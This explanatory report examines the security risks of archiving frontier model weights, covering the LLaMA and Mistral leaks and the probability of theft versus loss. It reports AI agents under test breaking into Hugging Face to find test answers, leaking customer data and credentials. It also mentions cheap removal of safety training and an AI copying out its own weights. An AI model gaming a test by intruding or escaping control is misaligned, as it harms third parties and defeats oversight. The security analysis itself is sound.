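# Security risks of keeping extra copies of frontier model weights in research archives

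## What a research archive of model weights is, and why extra copies are a worry

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds the results over many layers, and then gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the model predicts well. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without its developer's involvement.

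Model weights are stored as large files. In its study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put frontier models (those that match or exceed the best of their time) at terabytes of storage. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in 1.4 terabytes, or half a byte per weight, according to the trade news site Forkast. The files would fit on one portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second would transfer them in a little over three hours. RAND considers this size an advantage for the defender because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document. The size is less help against somebody who can carry a drive out of the building.

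### Why nobody can study a withdrawn model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini keep the weights of their main models on machines they control. Users send text to these closed models and get text back, so they have no copy of a model when its developer switches it off.

Models are withdrawn from service quickly. OpenAI defines a "shutdown" as the point at which a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, the interface through which other programs use it. The definition doesn't cover what happens to the model's files. GPT-5 reaches that point on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* to developers gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but OpenAI doesn't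 guarantee this.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, write that research on a retired closed model "expires" with it. They cite a test of whether a model can recognise prime numbers. OpenAI updated both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and scores on the test shifted by as much as 60%. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI can investigate why. Linguists who gathered machine-written texts for *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) could not include the original GPT-3, which they think is "probably lost forever". *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports a classroom experiment that was halfway through when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model under study, Codex, within a week, though public protest led the company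 to delay the withdrawal.

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 mentions of a specific, widely used model. In 42% of them, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. The median gap from publication to retirement was 538 days. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Nobody will be able to rerun these experiments once the models are retired, but the study doesn't measure how many of them anyone would want to rerun.

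The case for archives is that researchers lose access to models when companies retire them. In *AI Model History is Being Lost*, Vale gives the example of the GPT-3.5 variant that ChatGPT launched with in 2022. It changed how the public saw AI, yet independent researchers can no longer run new benchmarks on it or compare it with later models. Vale expects that people will one day want to examine old models for traits nobody has yet thought to look for, and worries that a company can get rid of an embarrassing model simply by retiring it. A reader who replied to Vale on the forum LessWrong added that safety researchers need old models as well as new ones, because many arguments for expecting AI to pursue aims its makers did not intend predict differences between models, and those predictions have to be tested. The only notable earlier discussion Vale found, Johnson and Obradovich's *New methods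 for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history and facilitate research* (2024), proposes that developers face no penalty for keeping outdated models available. It also suggests that developers could run old models on request, with users paying for access and monitoring, or that a public body or other third party could host them and benefit from economies of scale. Vale doubts that demand would cover the cost and would rather see the weights published, but admits that companies have no real incentive to publish them.

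### Where the weights could sit

A research archive stores retired or current models so that researchers can rerun experiments on them. How much security risk it adds depends first on who has the files. In this report, a holder is any organisation that controls a copy of the weights, and the attack surface is all the people, machines, interfaces and sites through which an attacker could reach the weights.

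Under developer retention, the developer keeps its retired weights and gives no copy to anyone else, as Anthropic promised in November 2025 in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. The files stay with a company that already has to guard them, but researchers depend on that company's goodwill and survival for any access.

Escrow adds a new holder, a third party that releases or runs the weights only under agreed conditions, such as the developer's bankruptcy. But if the escrow is sealed, nobody has reason to access the files until a condition is met, and the third party can keep them on storage with no network connection.

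An archive that runs models for researchers has to load the weights onto processors and accept queries, or whole programs, from outside. A university, library or public agency that operates one becomes a new holder of the weights, with a wider attack surface than a sealed escrow because it needs live machines, user accounts and staff to maintain both. If a developer offered the same service from its own servers, there would be no new holder, but the research interface would still be another way in for attackers.

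The most open arrangement is also the most useful to science. A closed model gives its users little besides text, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that research on a model's inner mechanisms is impossible without the weights. An archive that let researchers' code access the weights could therefore support experiments that the original product never allowed.

### The objection and its parts

The objection, in its strongest form, is that attackers could steal weights from an archive more easily than from the developer. The leading developers have large security teams and strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, yet RAND judged in 2024 that adequate protection would require far more investment than they were on course to make. A university archive would have a fraction of their resources, and a scientifically useful one would hold several developers' models in one place. The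 archive would let researchers repeat old experiments, but any loss from a theft would be permanent and would fall mostly on people who had no say in keeping the copies.

Some critics also apply the argument to developers keeping their own models' weights. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines an AI so dangerous that Anthropic has to shut it down in a hurry. He argues that keeping its weights could then be "unacceptably reckless", because an outsider might steal them or an AI might copy them out itself. He concludes that Anthropic should not have made its promise. His case is extreme, and most models are retired because a better one has replaced them. But it does show that the risk depends on what the model can do as well as on how many parties hold its weights.

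"Theft" also covers several different dangers, which call for different defences.

Outsiders may break in by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password, or physically entering a site. Each new holder of a copy gives them another set of machines and buildings to try. The defence is ordinary computer and building security.

An archive's system administrators need trusted access to do their work, so defenses against outsiders do little to stop an administrator who is bribed or coerced. RAND notes, however, that most uses of weights do not require free read access to the files. A holder can require staff and users to run the model through an interface that does not let them copy it.

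Approved recipients may pass the weights on, which is how Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. This risk exists only when an archive sends out the files. A sealed escrow sends them to no one until it opens, and an archive that runs the models itself never has to send them out.

Somebody may also secretly alter the stored files. RAND left this problem of integrity out of its study as important but separate, and discussions of theft tend to overlook it. It is serious for an archive because a rerun on altered weights would produce false results under the original model's name. An intruder could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn of backdoors in open-weight models, which pass through many hands before they reach a user. An archive's files pass through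 fewer hands, and changes to them are simple to check for. The developer can publish a cryptographic hash at the time of deposit, a short number computed from the whole file that changes if any part of the file does, and anyone with access to the file can later recompute it. This detects tampering only when somebody runs the check, which might not happen for years in a sealed escrow.

### What a thief gains

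Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) from the trained weights. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

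Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The same should hold for stolen models of that size. This is limited comfort, since a group able to break into a guarded archive is likely to be well resourced, but a leak would still not enable every criminal to run a frontier model.

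A developer cannot supervise a stolen copy of a model. A developer who hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit or ban users, update the safeguards and, as a last resort, switch the model off. Toh and Jain (2026) list these controls in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and observe that none of them work on a downloaded copy. Many safeguards, such as the filters that screen questions and answers, are separate programs on the developer's servers, and a thief would not run them.

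Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested what models can do without such safeguards. For their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they gave models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With their system-level safeguards off, the most capable American closed models completed 28.5 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, so the figure overstates how far the models would get against a well-guarded company. It also describes the newest models, whereas an archive would mostly hold older ones, and a stolen model loses value quickly as it ages. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, averaged 11 steps, and according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*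 it gets about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025.

The safeguards in the weights themselves come from training the model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, can undo this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives a figure of under $0.20 for doing so through a developer's own fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model, for less than $200 of computing. These early figures are not a guide to the cost for a model with trillions of weights. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models now exist in versions fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

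Developers can make this harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Casper and colleagues note that another team had no success with filtering on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and they hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. If so, resistance makes misuse take more time and money, which offers some protection against a casual misuser but less against a state.

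Closed models are also vulnerable, since the twenty-cent attack went through an official service. But the provider of such a service can detect the attempt and cut off the customer, as Toh and Jain point out, whereas no provider can intervene when someone modifies a stolen copy. Access through official services is also narrowing, as OpenAI will accept no new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform from 6 January 2027. A stolen copy may also endanger models that nobody has stolen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Few models resemble a developer's current product more closely than its predecessor, so a stolen copy of the older model could help attackers in the same way.

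No one can recall leaked weights, either. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's own releases. When an April 2025 update of GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, the company returned to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the weights and users were downloading them more than three million times a month. A developer cannot withdraw a stolen model either, and may not even know about the theft if the thief keeps quiet.

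These concerns apply only to weights that are still secret. RAND notes that once a model is public, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it, and the only remaining concern for an archive of open-weight models is alteration. The objection to extra copies is stronger for some closed models than for others. If a freely downloadable model has since matched the abilities of a retired closed model, stealing the closed one gives a thief little new power to do harm, though it may still reveal commercial secrets and clues about its successors. The objection is strongest for a model withdrawn while it is still more capable than any public model.

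## Leaks and break-ins: LLaMA, Mistral and Hugging Face

Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023 and became the most powerful language model that the public could download. It leaked through a programme meant to give researchers access, which makes it the nearest precedent for a security failure at a research archive. Two later incidents involved other kinds of holder. The first, in January 2024, involved a business customer of the French developer Mistral, and the second, in July 2026, involved Hugging Face, a company whose site stores other people's models.

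### LLaMA: files sent to approved researchers

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 as a family of four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the largest would fill about 130 gigabytes, less than a tenth the size of Kimi K3. Even so, it matched or beat much larger models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on standard tests, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

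Researchers applied for access to LLaMA through an online form, and Meta approved them case by case. It gave approved researchers the weights themselves so that they could fine-tune the models. Meta did not say in its announcement how strict the vetting was, and three months later two US senators were still asking how many people it had approved and by what criteria.

*Runaway LLaMA*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to the entire package on Friday 3 March, soon after Meta had started taking applications. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Somebody then filed a request on Meta's code page asking the company to add the link there. Analytics India Magazine took this as a dig at the application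 process, because the request put the link beside Meta's application form.

The same magazine reports that the leaker forgot to remove a unique identifier that Meta had included to trace leaks. If that is right, Meta could have found out whose copy was leaked, but this would not have undone the leak. The magazine found the download still working several days later, with no visible action from Meta.

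A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both worlds, because most of the public still had no practical access to the model while any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

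On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023), the two senior members of a Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the spread of LLaMA's weights. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and called the outcome regrettable but predictable, arguing that Meta had protected the files so lightly that it should have known they would spread. They asked what safeguards Meta had used and whether it had considered keeping the files and giving researchers access through an API or a sandbox (a closed-off environment on Meta's own machines). They also accepted the scientific case for sharing, writing that access to the full model allows kinds of research and testing that closed systems do not readily support.

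The letter contains little evidence of actual harm. It gives one example of misuse: people used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Its other example is Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took down after it gave incorrect and troubling answers. Meta had intended LLaMA for university researchers, so Alpaca is weak evidence about the leak. Blumenthal and Hawley also found that LLaMA would write a note from a supposed son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. That is a fair point about the model's missing safeguards, but it doesn't show that any fraudster had used it.

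The senators wrote only three months after the leak and acknowledged that the full extent of the abuse was not yet clear. It will probably never be known, because a spammer who runs a model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer, and nobody can tell from the text which model produced it. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which left spammers little reason to use the leaked files. The leak therefore gave the public this kind of model only a few months before Meta released one anyway. A developer that meant to keep its models closed would have lost much more.

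The weakness was in how Meta distributed the model. Once it had sent out complete files, their secrecy depended on the least trustworthy recipient. Each approval added to the risk, because it gave another person files they could post, but halving the approvals would have left the same flaw in place. Better computer security at Meta would not have helped, because nobody had to break in.

### Mistral: a customer's employee

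Eleven months later Mistral lost control of a model in much the same way, but through a commercial arrangement. Around 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" uploaded miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that users began to suspect the model was Mistral's because it used the same prompt format as the company's other models. Some guessed that Mistral had leaked it deliberately for publicity, since the company was known for releasing models unannounced.

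Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had built the model quickly by further training Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start work with a few selected customers. Mistral had quantised the leaked version, rounding the weights to shorter numbers so that the model would run on cheaper hardware, with some loss of quality. The leaked version also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify a copy.

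Neither the rounding nor the watermark limited the spread. Other users soon converted the files back to a full-size format and published their own fine-tuned versions. The conversion does not restore the detail lost in rounding, but it makes further training easier. The watermark may have led Mistral to the customer, though Mensch didn't say so. A watermark can help trace a leak afterward and may deter one, but it can't block copying, and it evidently did not deter this employee.

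Mistral did not try very hard to undo the leak. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", and the files were still up when VentureBeat published its article. He described the model as an old one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", and since the company regularly gave away weights, it probably saw little reason to get these taken down. The case is weak evidence of how a developer of closed models would respond to such a leak, or how much the leak would harm it.

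The Mistral leak does show that a model can be out of date for its developer and still be better than anything the public has. Mistral had finished the leaked model's main training run in September 2023, only four months before the leak, and had already moved on to better models. Yet in most of the early tests reported in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the leaked model equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model whose weights Mistral had published. In one test it came second only to GPT-4. Most models in a research archive would be considerably older than four months, but an archive that received models on the day they were retired could hold one like this.

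Mistral, like Meta, had handed over the files, but who held them also mattered. Mistral had chosen its customer but not the customer's employees, over whom it had no direct authority. An archive that lent weights to a university would likewise depend on students and technicians it had never met. The model leaked even though, by Mensch's account, Mistral had shared it with only a few customers.

### Hugging Face: a break-in at a site that stores models

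Hugging Face stores models, datasets and small applications called Spaces for the people who made them. Anyone can download the public ones, but customers also keep private material there. Of the three organisations, it is the most like a third-party archive, and its case is the only one that involved a break-in.

The intrusion ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried it out while looking for the answers to their test. No human had told them to attack the company.

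Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials (the passwords and digital keys that its services use). The company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customer data. In a later timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. They had also read some technical records of search queries. The company found no effect on any other customer-facing models, datasets or Spaces.

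OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion says that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one cluster of Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they copied some private test data into a dataset that anyone could read. A small amount of data that customers had entrusted to a third party therefore leaked.

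Neither company has reported that the agents took any model weights from Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the weights were secure, because the agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to take weights. The published accounts do not show whether an intruder with the same access could have taken a private model or would have met further barriers.

Hugging Face said it had verified that its own software packages were clean. For public models and datasets, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering, which is a weaker claim. The difference hardly matters to most of the site's users, but it would matter to an archive unless depositors had published hashes it could use to check the files.

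Hugging Face fixed the weakness that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened controls on what may run on its clusters, and changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, which is a concern for small archives staffed only during weekday hours.

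OpenAI's changes are more relevant to how weights should be stored. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company had never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and withdrawn it from researchers. It later said that it had moved the model's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different points in training) into restricted storage and removed the available copies from where researchers had been using them. It also began replacing the encryption keys.

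Both sides of the argument about archives can cite OpenAI's response. OpenAI reacted to a dangerous situation by reducing the number of accessible copies, as critics of archives would advise. But it kept the weights in conditions close to those of a sealed archive, so it evidently thought that storing even this model was an acceptable risk. The clean-up also showed how hard it can be to keep track of copies inside a single company. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every workload using this family of models, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint that was seeing little use. A developer's own copies may therefore be more numerous and more scattered than the phrase "the developer keeps the weights" suggests. An encrypted copy in an archive would add one more, but it might well be better guarded than some of the copies the developer already has.

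The Hugging Face intrusion happened because of a weakness in the organization holding the files, not because of the number of copies or any hand-over of files. Hugging Face is a large company with its own security team and automated detection, but it still lost control of part of its systems for several days. This supports the objection that a university or library could not protect weights against a capable attacker. But Hugging Face's business requires it to keep its systems online and accept material from huge numbers of strangers. A research archive could admit a few dozen known users, or keep the files offline and admit none.

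### What the known cases leave out

None of these incidents was a theft of closed frontier weights from their developer, and as far as public reports show, nobody had confirmed such a theft by early December 2026. Attackers have broken into some developers' systems, but without any known loss of weights. In May 2026, attackers who had tampered with widely used open-source software reached two OpenAI employees' devices and took a small number of credentials. NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library* reports that the company found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its intellectual property. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the large-scale copying American agencies warned of in September 2026 used the models' outputs, not stolen files.

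The known cases don't show that the developers' own copies are safe. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because the leakers posted the files publicly. A government that stole weights for its own use would keep the theft secret, and a company that discovered the theft might prefer not to announce it. The known cases therefore overrepresent enthusiasts who wanted to share a model, compared with the attackers whom developers have most reason to fear.

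Even a careful company can take time to notice what is happening on its own machines. OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure on about 17 July and asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. It didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. A skilled human thief would try not to leave logs, but Hugging Face recovered the agents' own, which helped it reconstruct some 17,600 of their actions, according to the timeline that Schneier quotes.

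The record also underrepresents cases in which a developer shares weights and nothing goes wrong. These cases do not make the news, and nobody has published a count of them. Calculating a leak rate from two leaks would require knowing how many researchers received LLaMA and how many outside parties hold copies of closed models today. Any percentage quoted for the chance that a recipient will leak a model, high or low, is therefore a guess.

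None of the three incidents involved a sealed archive. Meta and Mistral gave complete files to people who were meant to use them, and Hugging Face runs a busy public service. The incidents are good evidence against sending weights to outside researchers, and they give some reason to worry about any archive connected to the internet. They provide almost no evidence about the security of encrypted files on a disconnected drive in a vault. The closest example in these cases is the restricted storage where OpenAI put its research model in July 2026, but a few months without a reported theft is too short a time to judge it.

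## How much risk one more copy adds: a worked example

Too few leaks are known to estimate a rate of theft, so this example uses an invented archive, and its percentages for theft and loss are illustrative unless a source is given. A developer retires a closed model and keeps the files, and a university library asks for a copy so that researchers can rerun experiments. The arithmetic shows which inputs matter most, but not how dangerous a real archive would be.

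### The chance that somebody steals a copy

Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of getting the weights from the developer. To combine this with the risk at the library, work out the chance that every copy stays safe and subtract it from 1. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the yearly chances of theft at each holder, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ is the instruction to multiply the terms for all the holders together. The formula is exact only if the thefts are independent, meaning that a theft from one holder makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely.

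If the library guards its copy well, with a yearly risk of 0.5%, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.995, or about 5.5%. If it guards the copy poorly, with a yearly risk of 10%, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. The poorly guarded copy adds twenty times as much risk as the well-guarded one. It would take about 21 well-guarded archives to add as much risk as one poorly guarded archive. RAND advises developers to limit the number of systems that hold copies, but on these figures a minimum security standard for each holder would reduce risk more than a cap on the number of holders.

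RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways attackers get round an organisation's main defences, and gives everyday examples. Thieves stole a laptop onto which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had copied the records of 17.5 million people. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. Such copies are dangerous because the security team has not protected them properly or does not know they exist. With an archive deposit, both sides at least know about the copy and can inspect it.

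### Twenty years in storage

An archive is meant to last, so small yearly risks build up. A yearly risk of 1% becomes 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, over twenty years. A 2017 Stanford News interview about *Insider Threats*, a book on betrayal from within organisations, makes the same point that events that are improbable on any one day become highly probable over time. It gives the example of Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two American nuclear weapons laboratories where foreign intelligence agencies got insiders to hand over classified information. A library is unlikely to screen its staff more strictly than these laboratories do.

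The yearly risk would also change over time. Storer, Greenan and Miller (2006), in *Long-Term Threats to Secure Archives*, call time "an active adversary". An intruder with decades to spare can space out the steps of an attack so widely that software looking for known patterns never detects it. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, warn that preservation budgets go up and down, "possibly even to zero". If a library stopped paying for security, its yearly risk would rise above 0.5%. A deposit agreement could require the library to return or destroy the files if it could no longer afford to guard them.

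### If the harm falls each year

A theft in year fifteen would probably do less harm than one in year one, mainly because public models will have caught up. Suppose the risk of theft is 1% a year and the harm halves every year. The expected harm in the first year is 1% of what a theft would do at retirement, followed by 0.5% in the second year and 0.25% in the third. Over twenty years this adds up to about 2% of the initial harm. If the harm never fell, the total would be 18%.

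Three quarters of that 2% comes from the first two years. If the developer waits two years before handing over the copy, the archive's expected harm drops to about 0.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of security. It covers only thefts from the archive and gives expected harm as a share of the harm a theft would do on the day of retirement.

| Yearly risk at the archive | Chance of theft within 20 years | Expected harm if harm halves each year | Expected harm after a two-year wait |
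|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 18% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 88% | 18% | 4.5% |

A delay is little trouble for the library, but it hinders researchers. Many papers come out around the time the model they used is retired, or later, so a two-year wait would block reruns just when many readers might want them. The developer must also keep its own copy safe during the wait.

The halving is the weakest assumption in the example. It fails if public models stop catching up, perhaps because governments restrict their release. It also fails if better fine-tuning or software tools make the old model more capable than it was when its developer retired it. Some dangers don't depend on how a model compares with other models. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon remains dangerous until that help is available elsewhere or defences improve.

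Suppose the harm halves each year for three years and then stays at an eighth of its original level. At a 1% yearly risk, expected harm over twenty years is about 3.6% of the initial harm instead of 2%. The two-year wait reduces it only to 2.4%, because most of the expected harm now comes after the wait. Waiting is therefore much less effective when the danger lasts than when it fades.

*Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* (Smith, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who steal encrypted data now in the hope of decrypting it years later. That might still be worthwhile for medical records or state secrets, but it is less of a worry for model weights if the harm they could do falls over time. If that harm halves each year, a thief who needs ten years to decrypt the weights will have a model that can do less than 0.1% of the harm it could have done when stolen.

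### The same copy protects against loss

The extra copy also protects the model against accidents. Suppose a fire, a failed drive or a mistaken deletion has a 2% chance each year of destroying any one copy. If the developer has the only copy, the chance of losing the model within twenty years is about 33%. If the library has another, and accidents to the two copies are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Over twenty years the chance is about 0.8%, provided that whenever one copy is lost, somebody notices and replaces it from the other. If nobody checks, the chance that both are gone after twenty years is 11%.

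Baker and colleagues found a similar effect when they modelled data on two mirrored disks. The chance of losing the data over fifty years was 79% without checks for silent damage and 0.8% with three checks a year.

Librarians have long relied on extra copies. According to the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *lots of copies keep stuff safe*, the principle began at Stanford University as a way to preserve online journals. Its originators had noticed that printed journals survived because many libraries held them. The Stanford programme, LOCKSS, is named after the phrase's initials. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* recommend independent holders that do not trust one another and that compare their copies to find damage.

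Keeping many copies works for journals because a stranger reading one does no harm. Secret weights are lost only if every copy fails, but they can be stolen if a single holder's security fails. Keeping copies in separate buildings, with different software and different staff, protects against loss but also gives a thief more places to try.

In the example, a well-guarded library copy lowers the yearly chance of losing the model by 1.96 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 0.475 points. The copy is therefore worth making if a theft would do less than about four times as much harm as losing the model for good. A poorly guarded copy is worth making only if a theft would do less than about a fifth as much harm as the loss. Many retired models might meet the first condition after a few years, but few would meet the second on the day of retirement. Both conditions would be harder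 to meet for a developer with good backups of its own, because it would gain less from the library's copy.

Some information about the model, such as a hash of its weights, can safely follow the library principle. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can publish it in dozens of places while keeping the files in only two. The LOCKSS programme warns against relying on one central store of hashes, since an attacker who altered it could disguise changes to every copy.

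Splitting the files partly avoids the trade-off. In secret sharing, which Smith and colleagues review, a program turns a file into several shares so that, for example, any two of three can rebuild it but one alone reveals nothing. Suppose three libraries hold one share each, with the same 2% risk of loss and a 1% risk of theft. The yearly chance of losing the model is then 0.12%, and the chance that thieves get enough shares to rebuild it is 0.03%, compared with 2% and 1% for a single complete copy.

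The protection weakens if the shares stay unchanged for decades. Storer and colleagues imagine an attacker who steals one share and comes back for another ten years later. In the three-library example, the chance that thieves collect two shares within twenty years is almost 9%. The libraries can reduce it to about 0.6% by replacing all the shares each year with new ones that can't be combined with the old ones. Each share is as large as the original file, which makes the method expensive for the huge archives that Smith and colleagues have in mind, but a 1.4-terabyte model would need only three drives instead of one. The greater drawback is that nobody can run the model without first reassembling it, so the method suits a sealed escrow much better than a working research archive.

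### When one event reaches both sites

The theft figure of 5.5% and the loss figure of 0.04% hold only if each copy is stolen or lost independently of the others, which is rare in practice. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, criticise managers who assume that a backup component halves the chance of failure, because the same outside stress can hit both. A backup usually still helps, but by less than these managers expect.

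For accidental loss, the error from assuming independence can be large. Suppose one loss in ten comes from an event that destroys both copies, such as a faulty program that the developer and the library both use. The yearly chance of losing the model is then about 0.23%, nearly six times the figure for independent losses. When Baker and colleagues made a second fault ten times as likely to follow a first, their fifty-year risk rose from 0.8% to 7.8%. They also show how easily people overestimate independence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its backup across the river took over as planned, but staff could not get through the streets to reach it, and eventually it could not keep running unattended. *Correlated Failures* (2021) adds the example of ransomware, which can destroy every connected copy at once. If both sites encrypt the model with the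 same key, losing that key makes both copies unreadable.

If the developer and the library run the same flawed software, an intruder who gets into one may also get into the other, so the two thefts tend to happen together. A thief gains nothing from a second copy, so the risk that matters is the chance of at least one theft. For given risks at each holder, the overlap makes that chance lower than the formula suggests. With a 5% risk at the developer and 10% at the library, it could be as low as 10% instead of 14.5%.

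But the link may also raise the risk at each holder. If the library has a permanent connection to the developer, or shares an administrator with it, an intruder can use the weaker site to reach the stronger one. Suppose this raises the developer's own risk from 5% to 6%. The total with a well-guarded library is then about 6.5%, so the deposit has added about 1.5 percentage points of risk, three times the library's own 0.5%. The developer can avoid this by delivering the files on a drive and giving the library no account on its systems.

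The value of having separate staff for each copy is harder to judge. Baker and colleagues praise the British Library for ensuring that no single administrator could affect more than one copy of its digital collection. This limits the damage from one person's mistake, but it also puts more people in a position to leak a copy. In a similar dispute over guards at nuclear sites, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that adding guards could increase the risks they were there to reduce. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied by asking whether such effects were strong enough to cancel the benefit at the guard numbers of the time. An archive with one administrator probably gains from adding a second who must be present whenever anyone opens the vault, but it would gain much less from adding a tenth.

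### One sealed copy beside hundreds in service

Defenders of archives can point out that a popular model already exists in many copies. A developer has to load the full weights onto every group of processors that answers users, and RAND notes that the need to keep these copies online limits how far the developer can isolate them. If 200 such copies shared the developer's 5% risk equally and independently, each would carry a risk of about 0.026%, and the risk from one more would seem negligible.

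That estimate would be fair or even too high for one more copy on the same servers, because an intruder who can reach one of them can probably reach the rest. It is too low for a copy at a library, which has its own staff, buildings and software. Even the well-guarded library adds nearly twenty times the estimated risk, and the poorly guarded one adds several hundred times. The comparison also stops being accurate when the developer retires the model and takes its copies off the servers. If the developer's risk then falls to 1%, a well-guarded library copy brings the total to 1.5%, which a critic can describe as a 50% increase and a defender as half a percentage point.

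Smith and colleagues note that removable media stored offline have a smaller attack surface than online disks, so a sealed copy is still easier to guard than the copies in service. But "offline" covers different degrees of isolation. One expert told RAND that classified networks with no intended link to the internet still had about 300 unintended communications a year. A drive locked in a safe has no communications until someone connects it to a machine to check for damage. Baker and colleagues add that offline copies remain vulnerable to insiders, and that the harm insiders do may go unnoticed for longer because offline copies are more trouble to check.

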